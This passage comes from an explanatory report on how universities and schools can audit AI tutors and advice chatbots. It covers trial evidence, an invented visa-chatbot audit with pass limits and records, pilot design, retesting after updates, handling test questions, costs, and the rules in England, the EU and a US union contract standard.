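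The gains in Tennessee were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it". Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, instead emphasizes the study's estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That estimate is a reasonable argument for buying the exercises, which cost about $15 per pupil per year, but it provides little evidence about the tutor because pupils in the trial got both together.

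In the Maryland study, the estimated effect of access to the tutor on grades was −0.29 SD across all the courses, and the losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family at university. But only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole effect came through those users, they would have lost an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), roughly a fall from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the finding lacks face validity for this reason.

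Access to the tutor could have done harm in other ways, for instance if instructors taught differently once it was available. Participation in online course activities did fall by 0.90 SD. But with only 30 instructors, ordinary differences in teaching and grading could also explain much of the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the tutor caused harm, though it gives no reason to expect a benefit.

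An audit of the tutors' answers could not have predicted these three results. The tutors also ran on different models, but they differed more strikingly in how students came to use them. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around the tool, 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) similarly found gains from tools that instructors built for their own courses, such as a quiz that makes students explain an answer before they move on.

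The wider evidence is mixed too. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated a review that now covers 52 causal studies of generative AI in education. It includes the Sierra Leone trial but not the other two, which came out after its June 2026 cutoff. AI helped more often when students used it to understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. They found no evidence yet on whether gains last, and most of the studies are preprints.

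In an audit, satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a test of learning, because students have often enjoyed AI tools that taught them nothing extra. In one experiment, 344 pupils in England thought a chatbot more helpful than taking notes, yet those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered less.

Tutoring audits reward a model for holding back the answer, but the evidence that this helps students learn is mixed. In a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, unrestricted access to GPT-4 led to a 17% drop on later exams without AI, and a version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. But in an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may explain the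 difference, since teachers supplied it in Türkiye and the AI generated it in the American study. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't assume that the tutor that gives away the fewest answers will teach the most.

A correct answer leads more directly to a good outcome in advising than in tutoring. An applicant who learns the right deadline and meets it has what she needed, even if she later forgets the date. But the Maryland survey suggests one way good answers could still do harm. Students who used the tutor were more likely than other students in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. Likewise, an applicant who gets a quick answer about fees may never have the conversation in which an adviser notices that her passport is about to expire.

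### Good enough, compared with what?

The winner of a comparison may still be unfit for use, so the university needs a standard that doesn't depend on the other candidates. One option is to compare the product with what students have now. In an invented example, the office receives 1,000 visa questions a month. Advisers answer 600 and make a serious mistake in 1% of them. The other 400 arrive at night or wait too long, and in 3% of those cases the applicant guesses and gets something important wrong. The chatbot makes a serious mistake in 2.5% of its answers.

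| Who answers | Applicants seriously misled per month |
|---|---|
| Advisers only, as now | (600 × 1%) + (400 × 3%) = 18 |
| Chatbot only | 1,000 × 2.5% = 25 |
| Advisers by day, chatbot for the rest | (600 × 1%) + (400 × 2.5%) = 16 |

The chatbot is much worse than the advisers but slightly better than no answer, so replacing the advisers with it would be a mistake, but using it at night would perhaps be a small improvement. The night-time plan beats the current one only if the chatbot's serious error rate is below 3%. If the 2.5% estimate comes from 5 serious errors in 200 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%, so the university doesn't yet know whether the plan would help. It should compare the upper end of the interval, rather than the estimate, with the 3% limit.

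Human performance is a sensible standard, but an average across AI systems can mislead. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. That result pools 13 AI tutors for each section of the test, so it doesn't show that any particular product matches a human. The tutored participants also had a scheduled hour with their tutor, which the pupils in Tennessee did not.

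Comparing the chatbot with the present service can also set too low a standard. If the office is so slow that half its applicants guess, almost any chatbot will look good, though a clearer web page or an adviser on one evening shift might help applicants more. The university should therefore set absolute limits as well, such as an upper bound of 3% on serious errors and no cases in which the chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that they don't need a visa.

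A university can also decide not to deploy anything. Barshay reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students, and the university then held the tutor back. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the provost said the study had produced no clear findings. A good argument for deploying is that students use ChatGPT anyway, and the university's own product would at least have the right documents. A fair comparison should therefore include a general chatbot. But applicants will trust an answer more if it carries the university's name, and the university will be responsible for it.

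### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A serious failure can justify rejecting a use even when most of the six premises haven't been established. To reject a chatbot that repeatedly gives applicants from one country false visa advice, the university only has to believe that some applicants will ask similar questions and that the supplier hasn't fixed the fault. It doesn't need to know how well students phrase their questions or whether good answers lead to good outcomes. If the supplier says it has fixed the fault, the auditor should retest with new questions about other countries, because the fix may cover only the country in the original test.

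A pass supports a much narrower claim than that the model is ready to deploy. The university might write, "In March, this version, with these settings, made no disqualifying errors on 300 independent questions, so its rate of such errors on questions of this kind is probably below 1%." Dropping any of those qualifiers, for example to fit the claim in a brochure, means assuming something the audit didn't test.

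### A small supervised pilot

A pilot can test most of these premises, unlike an offline audit. Suppose the university randomly offers the chatbot to 200 of 400 applicants for eight weeks, while the others email the office as usual. For the first two weeks, an adviser approves every answer before the applicant sees it. After that, the chatbot answers directly, and an adviser reads its answers the same working day and contacts anyone they misled. If each applicant asks four questions and each answer takes two minutes to read, supervision takes about 27 hours.

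| Premise | What the pilot records |
|---|---|
| The questions are realistic | How many real messages resemble nothing in the test set |
| The product stays the same | Its answers to 20 audit questions, repeated every week |
| The model behaves as it did under test | Advisers' marks on live answers and on similar audit answers |
| Students get the same help | What applicants think they have to do, a week after asking |
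| Good answers lead to good outcomes | Complete applications by the deadline in each group |
| The product is good enough | Serious errors by the chatbot and by the advisers |

The university has to compare everyone it offered the chatbot with everyone it didn't, whether or not they used it. Barshay describes why in an account of Goblins, a maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who solved fewer, but they may simply have been more motivated. Applicants who choose to use a chatbot may likewise be more organised than those who don't.

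For a tutor, the university should assign whole classes to either get it or go without, because classmates share what they find. The University of Maryland's recruitment notice, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, describes this kind of design, in which some sections of large courses get the chatbot and others don't. The number of classes then matters more than the number of students, so a pilot with six classes can show how students use a tutor but not whether it raises their grades.

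Even with 400 applicants, the pilot can detect only large effects. If 80% of applicants normally submit a complete application on time, a pilot needs about 200 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90%, and about 2,600 for a rise to 83%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of the 200 applicants given the chatbot is refused a visa because of its advice, the true rate of such refusals could still be as high as 1.5%. The audit's deliberately difficult visa questions remain the better way to look for errors in that advice.

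Before the pilot starts, the university should write down what would end it early, such as one false statement about visa-free entry reaching an applicant. It should also name the person who can switch the chatbot off, and introduce the chatbot to applicants the same way it would after a full launch. If staff show the 200 applicants how to phrase their questions and nobody does so the following year, the pilot will have tested a different service from the one later applicants use.

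## Reusing a protocol: records, repeat tests and who requires them

Suppose a neighbouring university is considering the same visa chatbot and asks for a copy of the audit. The copy could save its staff weeks of work, but some parts will be more useful to them than others:

| Part of the audit | What the neighbour should do with it |
|---|---|
| Procedure, grading instructions, record template, analysis code | Copy it |
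| Questions about national visa rules | Copy them, after checking each answer key against the government's current page |
| Questions about fees, courses and campus services | Keep the topics, but write new questions and keys |
| Pass marks | Set its own |
| Scores | Ignore them, apart from serious failures |

The first university based its 3% limit for serious errors on how often its own applicants guess wrong when they get no timely answer. A university whose advisers answer every email the same day should set a lower limit.

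The scores describe one version of the chatbot, searching one university's documents. Even if both universities bought it on the same day, the neighbour's copy would search different pages and could make different mistakes. Serious failures are still worth passing on. If the chatbot wrongly told applicants from some country that they didn't need a visa, the neighbour should ask its own copy the same question first.

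Copying a procedure also requires a full description of it. ApplyBoard's paper explains its steps clearly but leaves out the system prompt and the number of questions, so others can run a similar test but not the same one.

### What the record should contain

A good record lets someone who wasn't there repeat the test and regrade the answers. In this invented example, the university has been using the chatbot since the spring, and the supplier wants to replace the model:

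| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the test | New model version, announced by the supplier on 20 August |
| Decision to make | Whether to move from version 4.2 of the chatbot to version 5.0 |
| Rule, dated 25 August | Move only if no answer wrongly says that an applicant needs no visa, and the upper 95% limit for serious errors is below 3%. A question counts as an error if any of its three answers contains one |
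| Product | Version 5.0, running on model Y2 according to the supplier's email of 24 August |
| System prompt | Supplier's own, text withheld; last changed on 18 August, according to the supplier |
| Settings | Public chat page, ordinary applicant account, memory off, new chat for every question |
| Documents | 212 university pages and 38 government pages, saved on 1 September |
| Questions | Set 2.0, with dated answer keys: 300 questions, 150 of them with serious consequences; 100 of the 300 hidden |
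| Answers | Three to each question, 2–6 September; all 900 saved with times and links |
| Graders | Two advisers, separately, for the 450 answers to serious questions (kappa 0.74 before discussion); a model judge for the rest, with its version and prompt on file; advisers rechecked 100 of its marks |
| Exclusions | Three minor fee questions, because the fees changed on 4 September; answers kept |
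| Interests | No payment from the supplier; neither adviser helped to choose the product |
| Result | A serious error on 1 of the 150 questions: upper limit 3.1% |
| Decision | Stay on version 4.2; retest with new questions once the supplier has fixed the fault |
| Next test | 1 March, or earlier if anything important changes |

Version 5.0 missed the limit by about a tenth of a percentage point. Because the university wrote its rule before the test, anyone who wants to overrule it has to do so openly and give a reason. Someone will probably argue, perhaps rightly, that a single mistake in 150 questions shouldn't hold up an upgrade.

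The raw answers matter more than the scores. If an adviser later discovers that one of the answer keys was wrong, the team can regrade the saved answers in a few minutes, but it couldn't do so from a score of 96% alone. The list of exclusions helps prevent an auditor from turning a fail into a pass by dropping a few awkward questions after seeing the marks.

Some fields may be hard to fill in. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a study of ten US suppliers by a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, found that none of those selling tutoring or writing tools clearly named the underlying model on its website. If a supplier won't name the model, the record should note the refusal. The time of each answer is then the best available substitute for a version number.

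### When to test again

The university should repeat at least part of the audit after any of these changes:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model makes mistakes that the old one didn't | The whole set |
| System prompt | An instruction to be brief removes a condition from an answer | All the serious questions, and those that staff should handle |
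| Document collection | The search finds a different page | Questions that the changed pages answer, plus 50 others at random |
| User group | Enrolled students ask about extending a visa, not getting one | New questions taken from that group's emails |
| Official rule | The chatbot repeats last year's figure | The affected questions, with new keys, on the day the rule takes effect |

The university can only react to changes it knows about. In *Study*, Apfel quotes Matt Moyer, the principal of a Pennsylvania elementary school, who found that some tools his school already used "had AI built in that we simply hadn't been told about". Lora Kaiser, who runs a non-profit that studies the market for teaching materials, wants suppliers to let schools opt in to new AI features. Few schools can insist on that yet, so they need a way to notice changes that suppliers don't announce.

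A weekly check of 20 questions takes little work and usually detects large changes. If an update breaks 10% of the answers, the chance that 20 random questions include at least one broken answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the update breaks only 2%, the chance is 33%. Asking the same 20 questions every week hardly improves those odds, but asking a different 20 each week raises the 33% to 91% after six weeks (1 − 0.98¹²⁰). This is possible because the record holds earlier answers to all 300 questions. An answer that differs from the earlier one only in wording is not a concern.

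### Publishing the questions or hiding them

Outsiders can't check an audit properly without seeing its questions and answer keys. A supplier whose model fails can also fairly ask to see what it got wrong, especially since some of the keys may be faulty. But if the questions and keys are published, models may be trained on them, which would make the next test unreliable.

The university can publish its procedure, prompts, grading instructions and code without that risk. It can publish the questions in stages. After each round, it might retire 50 hidden questions, publish them with their answer keys and all the answers given, and write 50 new ones. Outsiders could then regrade part of the audit, though with a delay. The retired questions should include any that the supplier has asked to see.

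The university can publish a hash of the questions it keeps hidden. This is the short code that Gai and colleagues used to show that nobody had edited their files. When the university releases the questions, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones. A hash doesn't show whether the questions are good, so the university could also let an adviser from another institution read them under a written confidentiality agreement.

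Contracts can help keep test questions out of training data. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a set of contract terms created by the American Federation of Teachers, a US union. It bans suppliers from using customers' data to train, benchmark or improve AI models, with a narrow exception for safety and security. Its definition of customers' data includes data that staff generate while using the product, so the ban should cover test questions they type in. But the terms protect only customers who have asked for them. A university trying out a product before buying it may not count as a customer, so it should put the same ban in its trial agreement.

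### Independence and cost

*Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that some school officials feel overwhelmed by the choice of tools, and an audit adds to their work. Writing 300 questions with answer keys takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Marking the 450 serious answers twice takes 45 hours at three minutes each, and two advisers spend another 10 hours between them rechecking 100 of the judge's marks. Running the test and writing it up takes 25 hours, which brings the total to 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. A retest takes much less time because most of the questions already exist.

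A college with one international adviser can't do this, but it could test only the 60 serious visa questions. If four colleges in the same country wrote 15 each, every college would spend 5 hours on writing instead of 20. They could also mark each other's answers, which would give each college a second grader with no stake in the purchase. The result would be imprecise, since even a test with no errors would leave an upper limit of 5% on the error rate.

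Most colleges cannot afford professional evaluations. Boston University's *Evidence-Based AI in Learning (EVAL) Industry Collaborative* offers independent studies of companies' tools, and says that fewer than 10% of AI tools in education have had any independent validation. A prize package that included such a study was worth $150,000, according to Boston University. The package paid for research into learning, which takes much more work than an audit of answers, but its value helps explain why suppliers usually pay for evaluations.

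A supplier's money is less of a problem if the supplier has no control over the work. The AFT standard is a good model. It requires the supplier to fund, within a year, a peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups of students. The union's academy or an independent academic institution picks the researchers, who control the method and the publication. The supplier's staff may advise, but the supplier can't edit, delay or suppress the findings. A university can copy these terms when a supplier offers to pay for an audit.

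A commitment to publish the results matters as much as who pays for the evaluation. If ten suppliers commission evaluations and publish only the three good ones, buyers will be misled about all ten. Accelerate, a US organisation that funds education research, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools in real classrooms during the 2025–26 school year. It promises in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) to publish a synopsis of every evaluation, including those with disappointing or inconclusive results.

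### England's standards

In January 2026, the Department for Education updated its product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges. The updated standards, *Generative AI* (2026), call for "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and again before the release of each new version or model. They also say that AI tutors should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt", and that suppliers should have robust and transparent evidence for their claims.

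These are sensible aims, but the department doesn't say how to test for them. A supplier could decide that ten pupils are enough or that a thousand are needed. It could count "is it 5?" as a genuine attempt or require a line of working. The previous version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), said that it focused on outcomes and did not prescribe approaches. The update describes the desired behaviour in far more detail but still has no test questions, sample sizes or pass marks.

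It also asks for little testing of accuracy. The tests of new versions are for "safety compliance", which in this document mostly concerns harmful content, security, privacy and pupils' development. If a homework chatbot often got algebra wrong, its supplier would fall short only of the general expectation that a product should "consistently perform as intended". The most promising requirement for an auditor is that developers publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates, because a school could ask for the results.

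Olivia Bailey, an education minister, told Parliament in a written answer that developers "must meet" these safeguards (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*). So far, suppliers have been announcing their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026) published a table explaining how its teaching assistant meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, claims that Oak National Academy's lesson-planning tools go beyond them. Both suppliers may be right, but without a common test a school can't tell which product does better.

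To provide clearer guidance, the department and the University of Oxford are building an online resource that illustrates the standards with imagined scenarios and product concepts, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*. These examples would help a school write test questions, but someone would still have to run the tests.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit. It treats some educational systems as high-risk, including those that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, or watch for cheating in exams. Article 9 requires suppliers to test these systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A buyer could compare those figures with its own results.

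These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the first group of high-risk duties, which includes the educational ones, to 2 December 2027. After that, suppliers of educational systems will generally assess their own compliance, and they will choose the metrics. A chatbot that only answers visa questions is probably not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the university used it to rank applicants.

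### The American contract standard

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Microsoft's Brad Smith signed the union's standard in September 2026. Education Week (2026) reported then that the union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since adopted the standard too, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promises the terms to every US school district from 1 November 2026, with no need to renegotiate the contract. The terms become enforceable once a district adds them, and about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December.

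Most of the standard sets specific requirements for data, security and harmful features. It covers the accuracy of answers in much less detail. An inaccurate answer does not in itself breach the standard, as long as the supplier has reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem. That is reasonable, but the standard also sets no acceptable error rate. The certifications it requires cover security, privacy and management, so a chatbot with all of them could still give false visa advice.

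The standard does require suppliers to test their tools for fairness across diverse groups of students. They must not deploy a tool that performs materially worse for students of colour, disabled students or English learners unless they disclose the limitation and present a plan to fix it. Suppliers choose the measure of performance, and a tool that performs equally badly for all groups would meet this requirement.

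The gap is clearest in the 25-item checklist that the union's academy has to complete before it deploys a product. Staff must test the data export and the administrative tools, and review the supplier's evidence on fairness and known limits, but no item requires them to ask the chatbot a question about a school subject.

The rules on updates are also weaker than an auditor would like. Suppliers can't introduce "material changes to how the AI operates" without giving notice and letting the customer manage the settings. But the standard doesn't say whether replacing the model counts as a material change, and the notice can be a post on a website. The checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but the section on changes sets no such period. A district should add a sentence that counts model replacement as a material change and sets the notice period in days.

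Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for a moratorium on classroom AI, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address effects on well-being and learning. That is too harsh on the data terms, which give districts rights they can sue over. Her criticism about learning is fair, because the standard doesn't require suppliers to show that students learn more. The terms also let districts that run their own audits export their students' questions at any time and use them to write the next test, but bar suppliers from benchmarking models on that data.

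### Suppliers' evidence and shared tests

Because suppliers face so little pressure to test, few have results to show. Only one of the ten companies that EdReports examined cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Two named an independent evaluator of any kind for an AI feature. One of those had a certificate for bias and transparency, and the other had a rating for learning quality.

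The ten companies aren't a representative sample. EdReports also looked only at what they had made public, so some may have unpublished studies, though a company with good results would normally advertise them. Sara Kloek of the Software and Information Industry Association told Apfel that for some suppliers the research "just may not be there yet". It is reasonable for a new feature to lack research, but that doesn't excuse marketing it confidently.

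Buyers can easily mistake older research or an alliance membership for evidence about an AI product. EdReports found that some companies displayed research on an older product on the page for its new AI version, even though the studies often predated the AI. Several pointed to their membership of alliances for responsible AI, which publish principles but don't evaluate products. Independent ratings of teaching quality have also become scarcer. Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, paused that work in January 2026 to focus on AI risks.

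Shared tests could cover some of the evaluation that individual schools can't afford. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), whose scan of AI tools for teachers found little independent evidence, is building an online testbed for such tools. AIR's *Evaluating and Comparing AI Tools for Teachers* describes a plan in which researchers first identify the most common and fastest-growing ways that teachers use AI. They then write benchmarks for teaching value, fit with different classrooms, ease of use and fairness, score the tools by computer and by human review, and try out the system with schools. Circi and colleagues intend to test continuously and update the results as the tools change.

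AIR promises to release the testbed and its checklists so that others can test new tools. These would be more useful to a school than a ranking, because the school could add its own curriculum and rerun the test after an update. They would be less useful to a university checking visa advice, because the project covers tools for schoolteachers.

*New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, describes a new portal that compares AI learning tools. The project found some strengths but warned that other products could hurt students' achievement. Before a school buys or drops a product because of a portal's verdict, it should find out who runs the portal, who pays for it, which version of the product they tested and when, and whether the verdict comes from students' test results or from reviewers reading the product's answers.
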